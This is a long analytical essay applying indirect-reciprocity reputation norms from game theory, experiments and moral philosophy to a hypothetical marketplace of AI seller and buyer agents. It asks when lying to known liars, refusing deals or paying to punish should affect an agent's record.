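Sigmund reports a less decisive result for simple standing and stern judging, which he calls "mild" and "stern". In a population of only these two kinds of judges, neither has an advantage, and any mixture of them stays as it is. If unconditional helpers or defectors are also present, the stern judges gain slightly on the mild ones when the two start out equally common. This gives little reason to expect agents to settle on one of the two by themselves.

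### Stern judging and the contest of tribes

Stern judging got its name and much of its prominence from *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006). Ohtsuki and Iwasa had studied which norms are stable once everyone has adopted them. Pacheco and colleagues instead simulated competition between norms, using 64 tribes of 64 members. Each tribe had a single norm, initially drawn at random from the 256 third-order norms, and each member had one of the 16 action rules. In each generation, every member met every other member of its tribe once. A witness judged the donor by the tribe's norm and told everyone else, with an error rate of one in a thousand. Members then copied action rules from one another, favouring those that had earned more.

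Occasionally two tribes came into conflict. In the simplest version, the tribe with the higher average payoff won. The losing tribe's norm then shifted towards the winner's, one verdict at a time, and a few members of the winning tribe replaced members of the losing one. Pacheco and colleagues ran this for 9,000 generations, recorded the norms in use over the next 1,000, and repeated the procedure 500 times for each value of b.

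Stern judging prevailed whatever form the conflicts between tribes took. It uses only the act and the recipient's record, although the tribes could have evolved norms that also used the donor's. Pacheco and colleagues attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity. Every encounter has one good move and one bad one, and a single good move is enough to restore a bad record. They also note that stern judging is a simplified version of a norm that the economist Michihiro Kandori proposed in the 1990s to explain how communities enforce cooperation.

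The simulation by Pacheco and colleagues resembles a set of competing marketplaces for AI agents, each with its own rating rule, where marketplaces whose users earn less copy the rules of more successful ones. If rating rules spread that way, stern judging has a good chance of becoming common. The simulation is less relevant to agents that each bring their own norm to a single marketplace, because every member of a simulated tribe had the same norm.

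They also found encouragement in online trade, where simple ratings support a lot of cooperation. But Sigmund notes that eBay's ratings reflect customers' satisfaction and ignore the customers' own reputations. Such ratings are first-order, so their success is better evidence for image scoring than for stern judging.

Later work with public records mostly supports the findings of Pacheco and colleagues. According to *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, the broad consensus is that stern judging yields the most cooperation of the second-order norms, followed closely by simple standing. Shunning and image scoring generally can't raise cooperation above 50 percent.

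### What lying to a known liar earns

Suppose the seller's agent has a good record and the buyer is a known liar. Disclosing the failing disk still costs the seller 1, and a good record is still worth 2.7. Let T be the seller's chance of having a good record after telling this buyer the truth, and L its chance after lying. Compared with telling the truth, lying gains it

1 + 2.7 × (L − T)

Under image scoring L is 0 and T is 1, so lying to the known liar leaves the seller 1.7 worse off, as before. Under simple standing both are 1, so the seller keeps its good record whether it lies or tells the truth, and lying leaves it 1 better off.

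Under stern judging, L is 1 and T is 0. A seller that tells a liar the truth loses 1 now and 2.7 later, so lying is better by 3.7. Telling the truth to an agent with a good record is better than lying by only 1.7. The seller therefore has a much stronger incentive to lie to liars than to be honest with agents with good records.

Wrong verdicts reduce these incentives but don't reverse them. If one verdict in ten is wrong, a good verdict is worth 2.16 instead of 2.7. Lying to a known liar is then better by 3.16 under stern judging. Under simple standing it is still better by 1, because errors affect both choices equally.

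Shunning gives the seller the same incentive to lie as simple standing does, a saving of 1, but for a worse reason. The seller gets a bad record whether it lies or tells the truth, so it may as well lie and save the money.

### Mistakes and bad records

We can apply these verdicts to the previous section's population, in which 5 percent of intended truths come out false, agents read a partner's record nine times in ten, and every agent lies to the known liars it recognises. Under image scoring, only about 66 percent of these agents had good records. Now suppose that observers always know the listener's record.

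Under simple standing, an agent gets a bad record only when it tries to tell the truth to an agent with a good record but lies by mistake. After any dealing with an agent with a bad record, it gets a good one. So if G is the share of agents with good records, G = 0.95G + (1 − G), which gives about 95 percent. A mistaken lie still earns a bad record, but an agent that lies in return keeps its good record, so the retaliation doesn't spread as it did in the image-scoring population.

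Stern judging does almost as well. An agent that meets a known liar gets a good record if it lies. It lies if it has read the record (probability 0.9), or if it hasn't read the record and tries to tell the truth but fails (0.1 × 0.05), so the total probability is 0.905. Then G = 0.95G + 0.905(1 − G), and G is again about 95 percent.

Shunning performs very badly. An agent keeps a good record only if its partner also has one and its own statement comes out right, so G shrinks by 5 percent with each round of turns. G halves about every 14 rounds, and eventually nobody has a good record, unless some wrong verdicts favour the agents.

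The table gives the earnings from one turn in each role. The last column is for a single agent that tries to tell everyone the truth while all the others sanction.

| Norm | Agents with good records | Sanctioning agent | Lone truth-teller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 66% | 1.31 | 1.77 |
| Simple standing | 95% | 1.82 | 1.78 |
| Stern judging | 95% | 1.81 | 1.65 |
| Shunning | 0% | 0.19 | −0.67 |

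### Agents that tell everyone the truth

Simple standing turns the advantage that unconditional truth-tellers have under image scoring into a very small disadvantage, 0.04 per pair of turns. This disadvantage comes entirely from telling the truth to the few known liars that mistakes have produced, so it would shrink towards zero if mistakes became rarer. Unconditional truth-tellers could then become common by chance, and liars would start to gain if the share of agents that act on bad records fell below about 37 percent.

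With stern judging the disadvantage is 0.16, four times as large, because a truth-teller loses its good record whenever it is honest with a known liar. This keeps the population ready to sanction. It is probably the best argument for stern judging, but it also makes the norm awkward for anyone who wants AI agents to be honest.

The lone truth-teller in this example has a bad record almost 10 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for the agents that lie to liars. Roughly half of its bad records come from honesty. Its loss grows with the number of liars. If one partner in five is a known liar, and mistakes are ignored, the truth-teller has a bad record after one turn in five and loses an average of 0.2 × 2.7 = 0.54 per turn as a result. It loses another 0.2 by disclosing faults to liars, so altogether it is 0.74 worse off than an agent that lies to every known liar. By comparison,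 honest dealing between two agents with good records yields only 2 for one turn in each role.

Stern judging can also give a bad record to an agent that has never lied to anybody, whereas under simple standing an accurate bad record always means that the agent lied to someone with a good record. A buyer deciding whether to believe such a seller would be wrong to treat it like a cheat, but the buyer gets a bad record itself if it doesn't. Even in the example, where everyone sanctions, about one bad record in ten belongs to an agent that told a known liar the truth because it hadn't read the liar's record.

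Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, observe that researchers still haven't agreed on how to judge someone who refuses to help the bad. They propose a norm called "staying", which leaves an agent's record unchanged when its partner has a bad one. In the example, a seller that deals with a known liar keeps its record whether it lies or tells the truth. Lying to the liar therefore saves 1 with no later penalty, as under simple standing. The share of good records is also 95 percent. A marketplace could apply this norm by ignoring reviews of deals in which the other party was a known liar.

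Staying is no better than simple standing at stopping unconditional truth-tellers from spreading. This may matter less among AI agents than in the models, where agents copy any strategy with a slightly higher payoff. If a developer sets its agents' policy and revises it once or twice a year, a payoff difference of 0.04 may never affect its choice. But developers may have other reasons to make their agents tell everyone the truth, and if most did so, known liars would go unpunished under either norm.

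### How a liar regains its good record

A known liar can recover under any of the leading eight by telling the truth to an agent with a good record. It gives up 1 and regains a record worth 2.7, so it has the same reason to be honest as an agent that never lied. Pacheco and colleagues describe stern judging as combining implacable punishment and prompt forgiving. Agents that made an honest mistake benefit most from this. Under the GrimK strategy of Clark and colleagues, a bad record never improves.

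Prompt forgiveness also limits the penalty for a lie, however much the liar gained. In the example every lie gains 1, but real deals differ in size. A seller's agent that can gain 5 by hiding a fault in an expensive machine will do so, because it loses only 2.7 from the bad record. It can then repair its record by describing a cheap cable accurately. Any marketplace that adopted these norms would need to make the penalty depend on the size of the deal, and a record that is only good or bad can't do that.

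Under simple standing and stern judging, a known liar also regains a good record by lying to another known liar, a verdict Sigmund calls rather odd. Both rules are second-order, so observers ignore the speaker's own record and see only a lie told to someone who deserved it. This does little harm in the donation game, because players meet at random and bad ones seldom meet each other. But agents in a marketplace can often choose their partners, so someone who runs two agents with bad records could restore both records by having the agents lie to each other about some worthless item.

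In the table of the leading eight, the norms L1, L2, L7 and L8 close this route. Under L1 and L2, a known liar can still recover by telling the truth to another known liar. Under L7 and L8, it can recover only through an agent with a good record. Closing the route requires observers to track the speaker's record too, but a marketplace with a shared database already has it.

*The Other Side of the Coin* (Glaubitz and Fu, 2024) considers forgiveness without apology. It studies norms under which observers update the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's. One version clears a bad agent once a good agent has refused to help it, treating the refusal as sufficient punishment. In the server example, a known liar would regain a good record once a good agent had lied to it.

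This helps permanent liars. Let u be the share of an agent's verdicts that follow its own statements, with the rest following statements made to it. A permanent liar is judged bad as a speaker and good as a listener, so its record is good a fraction 1 − u of the time. It earns (1 − u) × b per round, while an honest agent earns b − c. Liars therefore do worse only if u × b is greater than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, u must be above one third. If the two kinds of verdict are equally common, a liar earns 1.5 and an honest agent earns 2.

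Glaubitz and Fu find that such forgiving norms bring more cooperation, because fewer agents are stuck with a bad record after a mistake, but also make it easier for defectors to invade. Murase and Hilbe report a more general version of this trade-off, in which the faster a norm corrects errors, the larger the benefit of cooperation must be to keep it stable.

### Do people judge by standing?

If standing works so much better than image scoring, we might expect people to use it. *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) tested whether they do, in a 16-round game with 23 groups of seven. Each group had six ordinary participants and one player secretly instructed never to help. Image scorers and players who judge by standing would both refuse to help this player, so the test was how the others then treated the participants who had refused. Image scorers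 would penalise them, whereas players who judge by standing would consider the refusal justified.

According to Milinski's later review, participants penalised those who had refused the player who never helped almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. These refusers also refused other people less often, which makes sense if they expected to lose reputation for a justified refusal and wanted to make up for it. Twelve of the groups received second-order information, about whom each recipient had refused, and eleven received only the recipient's own choices. This made no obvious difference, probably because all participants had watched every interaction anyway. Milinski reports that Gary Bolton and colleagues obtained similar results.

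Milinski's explanation is that standing is too demanding for people, who must trace a chain of earlier refusals and can't reach a judgment if one link is missing. By contrast, an image score of +15 stays positive even if the observer missed a few acts. Sigmund likewise suggests that higher-order judgments may be mentally taxing. This explanation wouldn't apply to AI agents on a platform that stores every verdict.

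In *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) gave donors no second-order information. Sixteen students at a time played 80 rounds, and in each round a donor could give up 6 points to provide 15 to a recipient. For half of the rounds, each student had a public score showing their last five choices. Donors couldn't tell from the score whether a refusal had been punishment or selfishness.

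When the recipient's score was public, donors whose own score was public helped 74 percent of the time, against 37 percent for donors whose score was private. About 15 percent of the students helped only to protect their own score, ignoring the recipient's, and they earned more than the others. So players who sanctioned did worse, as the payoffs under image scoring imply. Helping remained common over the 80 rounds, but strategies in the simulations take much longer than that to drift.

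Other experiments found that people use the context of an act when they can get it easily. *Reputation based cooperation*, a 2016 paper, reports an experiment in which participants sought second-order information. Gaudeul and colleagues predicted four strategies, one of which was to refuse only people who had refused a helper. This amounts to standing with a memory of two steps. In their experiment, they also varied how much helpers gave up relative to the recipient's gain, and the mix of strategies changed as their theory predicted.

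The experiments don't measure quite the same thing, which may explain some of the disagreement. Milinski and colleagues inferred the norm from choices in a fast-moving group, while Gaudeul and colleagues elicited strategies that depend on a short, explicit label. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, argue that experiments often fail to capture the complexity of the reputations in the models. The experiments comparing image scoring with standing also can't show whether people follow stern judging, because how participants treat a justified refusal doesn't show how they would judge someone who had helped the player who never helps.

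## Should sanctioning a known liar count against the punisher?

So far, agents could sanction a known liar only by lying to it in return. In a real marketplace, the seller's agent could also decline to answer the liar's questions, refuse to sell to it, pay to have it penalised, or warn other agents. Most of these sanctions involve no false statement, so whether a sanction should count against the punisher may depend on which one it chose.

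### What each sanction does

Lying to a known liar benefits the punisher immediately. If the seller's agent hides the failing disk from such a buyer, it saves 1 unit and the liar loses 3. Bystanders can lose too, because a liar that resells the server may pass on the seller's misleading written description to the next buyer, who will then rely on it.

Lying to a known liar, though, does no more damage than silence if the liar knows its own record. If every agent with a good record lies to known liars, a known liar that checks its record will expect lies. A disk is either failing or sound, so if sellers always told the liar the opposite of the truth, it could reverse what it heard. If they told it that every disk was sound, it would learn nothing, just as it would if they kept quiet.

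The seller's agent can withhold information in two ways. It can sell the server without mentioning the disk and let the buyer assume that all is well. This also gains it 1 unit, and the record counts it as a lie, like the original offence. Or it can announce that it doesn't describe its machines to known liars. This misleads nobody, but the agent has to do it for sound machines too, or its silence would reveal the faulty ones. It then loses the extra that a buyer would have paid for a machine known to be sound.

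If an agent refuses to deal with a known liar, both sides lose the whole deal. The liar's user also loses, and may not have known that their agent lied.

A marketplace could also let agents pay a fee to have a liar's deposit cut. In Kim and Murase's example, restated for the server, the punisher gives up 0.5 and the target loses 4. An honest agent with a bad record by mistake also loses 4 if punished.

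Warning other agents takes only a message, although the liar may retaliate. A true warning harms only the liar, but reports about liars need their own safeguards because a false one can ruin an honest agent's trade.

| Sanction | Punisher's immediate gain or loss | Who else it can harm | Lie on the punisher's record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying back | gains 1 | anyone who later relies on the statement | yes |
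| Selling without mentioning the fault | gains 1 | later owners of the machine | yes |
| Openly declining to answer | loses the premium on sound machines | the liar's user | no |
| Refusing to deal | loses its gain from the deal | the users on both sides | no |
| Paying to penalise | loses the fee | agents with a bad record by mistake | no |
| Warning others truthfully | loses almost nothing | nobody | no |

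Under simple standing, no sanction in the table counts against the punisher, because observers forgive any harsh treatment of an agent with a bad record. Stern judging even gives the punisher credit. Oddly, though, an agent that truthfully warned one known liar about another would lose its good record under stern judging, because that rule treats telling a known liar any truth as bad.

### What goes on the record

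Under image scoring, whether a punisher loses reputation depends on which acts observers score. In the donation game, they score every unkind act, so a punisher loses reputation for all six sanctions. A marketplace designed to promote honesty could instead record only whether an agent's statements were true. A punisher would then lose reputation only for the two sanctions that involve deception.

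Letting sellers refuse a sale removes much of the trouble that image scoring causes. A seller that lies to a known liar saves 1 but loses a record worth 2.7, whereas a seller that refuses to sell to the liar loses only the deal. Observers don't have to judge whether the buyer deserved its treatment, because a refusal doesn't need to be justified.

If observers excuse lies told to known liars, a cheat can first get its victim listed as a liar so that its own lie is excused. Its expected loss from cheating an honest buyer is 2.7 times the chance that the excuse fails. Cheating brings in 1, so the cheat gains on average if the excuse succeeds more than about 63 percent of the time. It also benefits whenever an honest buyer is listed as a liar by mistake.

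The excuse also makes it harder to judge how much an agent's statements are worth. If a listener gains 3 by believing a true claim and loses 3 by believing a false one, an agent that always tries to be truthful but makes a mistake 5 percent of the time gives its listeners an average gain of 2.7 per claim. An agent that lies to the known liars it recognises, when one partner in five is a known liar, has a spotless record under simple standing, but only about 78 percent of its statements are true. Someone who comes across one of those statements without knowing who it was meant for can expect to gain about 1.7 by believing it. This could happen often, because messages between AI agents are easy to copy and forward.

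### Lying to liars in moral philosophy

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person may lie to someone who doesn't deserve the truth. MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, describes a tradition that allows it. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates calls some lies useful against enemies, and Clement of Alexandria, an early Christian theologian, thought Christians could tell untruths to protect their community from persecutors. Some writers in this tradition held that all lying is forbidden but that an untruth told for a just reason isn't a lie, while others held that some lies are permitted. Timmermann (2025), in *Kant's Duties of Truthfulness*, finds in the early modern debate a related distinction between *mendacia* (objectionable lies) and *falsiloquia* (innocent false statements).

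A marketplace that wanted to excuse lies to liars could either leave them out of its records or record them as lies with an excuse attached. The second is better for third parties, who could at least see how often an agent says false things.

In a 1797 essay, translated in *Kant's Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works* (2014), Immanuel Kant took the strict view that a householder must not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is inside. If the truth leads to the victim's death, Kant holds, it has harmed him by accident, which is different from doing him wrong. *Bidding farewell to Kant's murderer at the door* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) says Kant's argument is that a right to lie would undermine the possibility of contracts. It calls this argument "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to a pamphlet that Michaelis published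 in 1750. The argument does suit a marketplace better than the murderer case, since what the seller's agent says about the disk is in effect part of the terms of sale.

Kant was less strict in his lectures on ethics. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, quotes him saying there that malicious people could exploit someone who was always truthful, and that if such a person can't save himself by staying silent, his lie is "a weapon of defense". She tries to work out what Kant's theory should have said about the murderer.

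Korsgaard starts with Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which rules out a way of acting if it would stop working once everyone did it. False promises fail because nobody would believe them. But a lie to a would-be murderer would still work even if everyone told one, because he assumes you don't know what he is. The Formula of Humanity, which says to treat people always as ends and never merely as means, is stricter. Korsgaard reads it as forbidding every lie, because people can't assent to a transaction without knowing what it is. Even so, she thinks the formula can vindicate lying to a liar, who is trying to use your honesty as a tool. She concludes that morality needs special principles for dealing with evil, alongside the ideal that normally applies.

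Korsgaard's argument doesn't carry over to known liars in a marketplace, because it relies on the murderer's belief that he has deceived you. Philosophy, et cetera's *Korsgaard's "Inquiring Murderer" problem* (2010) points out that the argument helps only in some cases, and that in others Korsgaard seems committed to Kant's answer. Korsgaard says that if murderers announced their business at the door, the universal practice of lying to them might not work. A public record likewise exposes every known liar. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* goes further and argues that the Formula of Universal Law forbids lying to murderers in any case, because of the logical form of Kantian maxims.

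The self-defence argument covers only a lie that counters a deception in progress, but a known liar has a bad record because of something it did earlier, usually to somebody else. When it asks whether the disk works, it may only be trying to find out. In his lectures, Kant also allows a defensive lie only when silence isn't enough, and a seller's agent can nearly always decline to answer or walk away.

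An agent can't always protect private information by declining to answer. Suppose the buyer's agent is bluffing about its budget and asks whether 800 is really the seller's lowest price. If the seller's agent declines to answer, the buyer will guess that it isn't. A false "yes" would come close to what Kant's lectures permit, because the buyer's agent is deceiving the seller's agent at that moment and silence would give the answer away. But to excuse only such lies, observers would have to establish that the buyer's agent was bluffing and that the seller's agent knew it, which is far harder than looking up a bad record.

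Korsgaard also considers a philanthropist who pretends to take a survey so that he can find deserving people to give money to. If you saw through him, you could lie and collect the money. Her argument can't show this to be impermissible, since he is a deceiver too, but she sees no good reason to do it. She thinks the best response is to tell him you know what he is up to. An agent that openly declines to answer a known liar does much the same.

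Sissela Bok, whose 1978 book *Lying* has a chapter on lying to liars, thinks that lies are sometimes justified but starts from a strong presumption against them. As Fullinwider paraphrases her reasoning in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, liars free-ride on other people's honesty, without which nobody would believe them. They also convince themselves too easily that they have a good cause, while their victims seldom concede any justification. Bok therefore proposes asking whether a reasonable public, including people unlike the liar, would accept the lie and the reasons for it.

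That test is useful here because the public includes agents other than the liar and the punisher. The liar may have no grounds for complaint when somebody lies to it, but the next person to buy the server from it does. That buyer would have no complaint if the seller had refused to sell to a known liar.

### Why refusal needs support

If agents could lie back to a liar without penalty, they would do so unprompted, because it saves them money. But an agent will usually refuse to deal only if it gains something by refusing. Suppose a seller with a bad record now tells the truth 90 percent of the time. With the payoffs above, believing the seller is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 on average to a buyer's agent, so each self-interested buyer will deal with the seller.

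*Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) gives a general rule that a way of acting is stable only if any alternative with a higher immediate payoff earns a bad reputation. In the donation game, refusing a bad partner saves c, so simple standing can work without observers marking down agents that help bad partners. In the server market, the buyer gives up 2.4 by refusing. Dealing with the liar therefore brings a higher payoff, and refusal will last only if observers mark down the agents that deal.

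Under stern judging, a buyer that deals with a known liar loses its good record, which deters it if that record is worth more than 2.4. With the earlier numbers the record is worth 2.7, so the buyer refuses. But if other agents read its record less than 80 percent of the time, or if more than about 6 percent of verdicts are wrong, the buyer does better by dealing. A past liar that tells the truth more than 95 percent of the time is also worth dealing with, even if the buyer loses its good record. Agents might reasonably want to forgive such a seller, but then a seller could lie once in twenty deals without losing any customers.

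Without any support, agents would still refuse sellers that lied more than half the time, because believing them loses money. But a seller could lie in nearly half its deals before buyers had a reason of their own to leave.

All this assumes that the buyer can't get a similar server elsewhere. If an honest seller offers the same machine, dealing with that seller is worth 3, and choosing the past liar would lose the buyer 0.6. Competition can therefore greatly reduce the support that refusal needs, at least for ordinary goods with many sellers.

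To apply stern judging to refusals, a marketplace has to record who dealt with whom as well as who lied. Separate marks for the two would let a reader distinguish an agent that lied from one that bought something from a liar.

Refusal also shuts out agents that lied by mistake. In the earlier population, 5 percent of intended truths come out false and agents read a partner's record nine times in ten. Suppose these agents refuse known liars instead of lying to them, and a known liar can recover by telling anyone the truth. A known liar then gets to speak only when its partner hasn't read its record, so it waits about ten turns. In the long run about 66 percent of agents have good records. The share was the same when agents lied back under image scoring, although there it was the punishers who lost their good records.

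A time limit on bad records would help. If they also lapsed after five turns on average, about 85 percent of agents would have good records, and an agent that lied would still lose most of its deals for three or four turns.

### Paying to penalise

Agents could instead make a bad record more harmful to its holder by penalising liars at a loss to themselves. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's earlier work left this option out. Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009) add it as a third choice for the donor, who can give up α to reduce the recipient's payoff by β, and test all 64 second-order norms with each of nine action rules. Two of these action rules can sustain cooperation. Donors help good partners under both, but they refuse to help bad partners under one and punish them under the other.

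Norms that support paid punishment give an agent a bad reputation if it merely refuses a bad partner, because refusing is cheaper than punishing. Under such a norm, a seller's agent that declined to sell to a known liar would lose its good record for not paying to have the liar fined.

In exchange, cooperation survives with less accurate records. With refusal, the accuracy q must exceed c/b. With punishment, it must exceed the larger of c and α, divided by b + β. But when verdicts are wrong, agents punish good partners, and each time both sides lose. If a share m of verdicts is wrong, an agent earns on average

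(1 − m)(b − c) − m(α + β)

where refusal would earn it (1 − m)(b − c). Whenever both rules are stable, refusal gives the higher payoff. Punishment is best only where the records are too inaccurate for refusal and still accurate enough for the punishing population to earn more than one in which nobody helps.

That range is narrow. Ohtsuki and colleagues give an example with b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2. Refusal is best if q is above 1/2, punishment is best between 3/7 and 1/2, and below that everyone does better by never helping. Raising β to 2.5 eliminates the middle range. The server has no such range either. With b = 3, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 4, refusal works down to a q of 1/3, but punishment beats a market with no help only if q is above about 0.38. Between 1/7 and 0.38, the punishing market would be stable, but its members would be worse off than if nobody ever told the truth.

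Ohtsuki and colleagues also simulated two groups whose members could move if the other group earned more. One group's norm called for members to give up some of their own payoff to punish others, and the other's did not. The group without this kind of punishment quickly won. The same might happen among marketplaces that compete for users.

*Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (Murase, 2024) drops the assumption behind these results that observers always see correctly what the donor did, and adds a chance that they mistake a refusal for help. This is the closest of these models to undetected lying, since a liar wants its statement to pass for the truth. If observers detect only a share ξ of refusals, refusal sustains cooperation when qξb exceeds c, and punishment does so when qξ(b + β) exceeds c and q(b + β) exceeds α. When other errors are rare,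 punishment is the best option over a much wider range than Ohtsuki and colleagues found.

Punishment stays rare because an undetected lie doesn't lead anyone to punish an honest agent. It therefore reduces earnings very little, while the threat of losing b + β rather than b makes up for the lies that nobody catches. Without punishment, lying about the server stops being worthwhile only if buyers discover more than 37 percent of hidden faults. A penalty of 4 lowers that threshold to about 16 percent.

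Murase's model also shows how stern judging can penalise punishers by accident. An agent that refuses to help a bad partner gets a bad reputation under stern judging if observers mistake the refusal for help. Under simple standing it keeps its good reputation, because helping a bad partner is also acceptable. By his formula, if observers mistake half of all refusals for help and get 5 percent of verdicts wrong, cooperation is 95 percent under simple standing and about 91 percent under stern judging.

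Kim and Murase find that costly punishment helps when records are sometimes unavailable or observers miss bad acts. It does harm when observers assign wrong reputations or intended help fails, because agents with good intentions then get punished. Kim and Murase liken punishing only partners with a definite bad record to the presumption of innocence.

AI sellers would make several of these errors at once. Hidden faults strengthen the case for punishment, and misread diagnostics weaken it. In the population where 5 percent of intended truths come out false, a penalty of 4 and a fee of 0.5 would reduce each agent's earnings by about 0.2 out of roughly 1.8 per pair of turns, and most of that loss would fall on agents that had made honest mistakes. A marketplace that could tell mistakes from lies might avoid this by penalising only proven lies.

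Sasaki and Uchida (2026), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, reach a more favourable conclusion about punishment. Agents in their model help anyone if somebody has just helped them. Otherwise, they help good partners and give up some of their own payoff to punish bad ones. Observers call an agent good only if it does all of this, so an agent that helps a bad partner without having just received help gets a bad reputation and becomes a target for punishment.

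In this model, the population settles into either a stable mix of such agents and agents that never help, or a state where nobody helps. Without punishment, the share of reciprocators in the mix is (b − 2c)/(b − c), which is one half with the server's numbers. Punishment raises that share, and it also raises average earnings if it is efficient enough and b is large enough relative to c. The permanent defectors keep unconditional helpers from spreading, because unconditional helpers who help them get a bad reputation.

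Sasaki and Uchida leave out errors in assigning reputations, which made punishment wasteful in the 2009 model by Ohtsuki and colleagues. Sasaki and Uchida's result therefore shows that punishment can be worthwhile when reputations are assigned without error, which doesn't contradict the 2009 result.

### Whether punishers earn trust

The models assign reputations by rule, but researchers can test in experiments whether people think better of punishers. Jordan, Hoffman, Bloom and Rand published such an experiment in 2016. In the first stage, a participant watched someone keep all their money instead of sharing it, and could pay to reduce that person's winnings. In the second stage, a new participant chose how much money to send to the first participant. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the recipient decided how much to give back.

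Participants sent 62 percent of their money to people who had punished and 45 percent to people who hadn't. This extra trust was justified, because punishers returned 45 percent of what they received and the others returned 37 percent. So punishing improved people's reputations, at least when they had paid to punish somebody who hadn't harmed them personally.

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, repeated the experiment with agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model. Punishing cost the agent $2 and the selfish player $6. The agents sent 50 percent to punishers and 41 percent to non-punishers. Punishers returned 55 percent, while non-punishers returned 45 percent. The direction was the same as with people, but the difference in trust was about half as large.

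The agents' behavior depended heavily on the prompts. Every agent punished when none were assigned personalities. Agents sent about the same amount to punishers and non-punishers unless an extra prompt told them to consider what kind of person their partner was. Cross and colleagues added prompts like these until the agents reproduced the human results, so the match shows that language models can behave this way but is weaker evidence of what they do by default.

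When the agents knew that their later partner would see their choice, 64.8 percent punished, compared with 48.9 percent when they knew it would stay private. Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point difference to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to intrinsic motivation. They present the difference as a prediction that experiments with people could test. The intrinsic motivation explanation is uncertain, since a language model may punish simply because it learned from text in which people disapprove of selfishness.

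The most relevant feature for the server market is that the punisher gave up money to penalise a selfish stranger, which gave observers a reason to trust them. A seller's agent that lies to a known liar saves money, so its conduct looks the same as a cheat's and gives observers no such reason. This is an inference from how the signal works, because the experiment didn't include lying as a sanction.

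Cross and colleagues also repeated a 2014 experiment on warnings and exclusion by Feinberg, Willer and Schultz. People in groups of four contributed to a shared fund, and in some rounds they could send notes about a group member to that person's next partners. Contributions were higher when people could send notes, but still declined from round to round. When people could also vote to exclude someone, contributions were higher still and grew over time. GPT-4o agents contributed more with exclusion than with notes alone only after the researchers prompted them to think about their long-term earnings. Both the notes and the votes were anonymous, so nobody could gain or lose reputation by punishing.

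## Keeping reports about liars truthful

So far, the wrong verdicts in the record have mostly been accidents. But some agent has to report each lie, and that agent may have its own reasons to lie. A buyer's agent that regrets its purchase could claim that the seller hid a fault. A rival seller could spread the same claim to win customers. If the seller did hide a fault, another agent from its company could still vouch for it. Giving agents a reputation for truthful reporting as well would raise the same problem, because that reputation would rest on reports about their reports, and the agents making those could also lie.

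### When reporters can lie

Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a population in which reporters can lie. They started from the 2009 model of costly punishment by Ohtsuki and colleagues, in which 100 agents play the donation game and each keeps a private list of opinions about the others. Between games the agents gossip, with one agent asking another about a randomly chosen third and adopting whatever opinion it hears. In the original model, reporters passed on their true opinion except by mistake. Számadó and colleagues let four reporting policies compete, in which agents report their true opinion, always say "good", always say "bad", or say the opposite of what they believe.

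Initially, 80 percent of the agents reported honestly, and 80 percent helped good partners and either refused or punished bad ones, depending on the norm. The rest had random policies. For each of the four norms, the researchers ran 100 simulations at each of 17 values of b between 1 and 5, with c at 1. They counted cooperation as surviving if it was still above 5 percent after 10,000 generations, a low threshold. The table gives the number of surviving runs out of 1,700. It includes a version that began with 90 percent instead of 80, and one in which punishment took 6 from its target instead of 4.

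| Norm | 80% start | 90% start | Harsher punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 96 | 107 | not run |
| Shunning | 89 | 105 | 120 |
| Image scoring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stern judging | 0 | 0 | not run |

Even the best of these results is a survival rate of only 7 percent, because nothing in the game selects for honest reporting. Agents neither gain nor lose from what they report, so reporting policies spread or disappear by chance, and by the end of the runs their frequencies looked random. Cooperation still needs the record's accuracy, q, to stay above c/b. In the server sale, if each agent relies on a single report, cooperation requires fewer than a third of reports to be false, and nothing in the game keeps the share that low.

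Gossip among honest agents normally corrects mistakes. Számadó and colleagues calculate that if one agent in a hundred has the wrong opinion of a seller, correcting it takes about 67 exchanges about that seller on average. Agents that reverse what they hear prevent this. When most messages about the seller are favourable, these agents mostly pass on unfavourable ones, so the less common opinion spreads. The population stays divided however long the agents talk, and honest agents repeat lies they have heard and believed.

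Simple standing and shunning lasted longer because both give a seller the same verdict for dealing with a bad buyer, whether it helped or refused. A false report about the buyer reverses the observer's verdict on the seller in either case under stern judging, but only after a refusal under simple standing. The advantage of simple standing also depended on the payoffs. It collapsed as quickly as stern judging at low values of b, and lasted as long as shunning or longer at high values.

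Számadó and colleagues list some conditions under which honest signals can evolve: the two parties have a common interest, lying harms the liar, or listeners can cross-check what they hear. None of these holds in a large population of strangers who exchange messages that take no effort to send. Cross-checking has a further problem, which Számadó and colleagues call "second order honesty". An agent that catches a false report still has to convince the others, who have no more reason to believe it than to believe the original reporter.

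Cross-checking did work in a 2004 model by Nakamaru and Kawata, which Számadó and colleagues review. In this repeated prisoner's dilemma, some defectors spread good rumours about themselves. If agents interacted often enough, these liars couldn't take over from strategies resembling tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, or from agents that passed on a good rumour only if their own dealings with the subject supported it. With few interactions, the liars spread. A marketplace could copy the rumour check by accepting praise for a seller only from agents that have bought from it, though this would help only if buyers dealt with the same sellers often enough to judge them.

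### Putting the reporter's own record at stake

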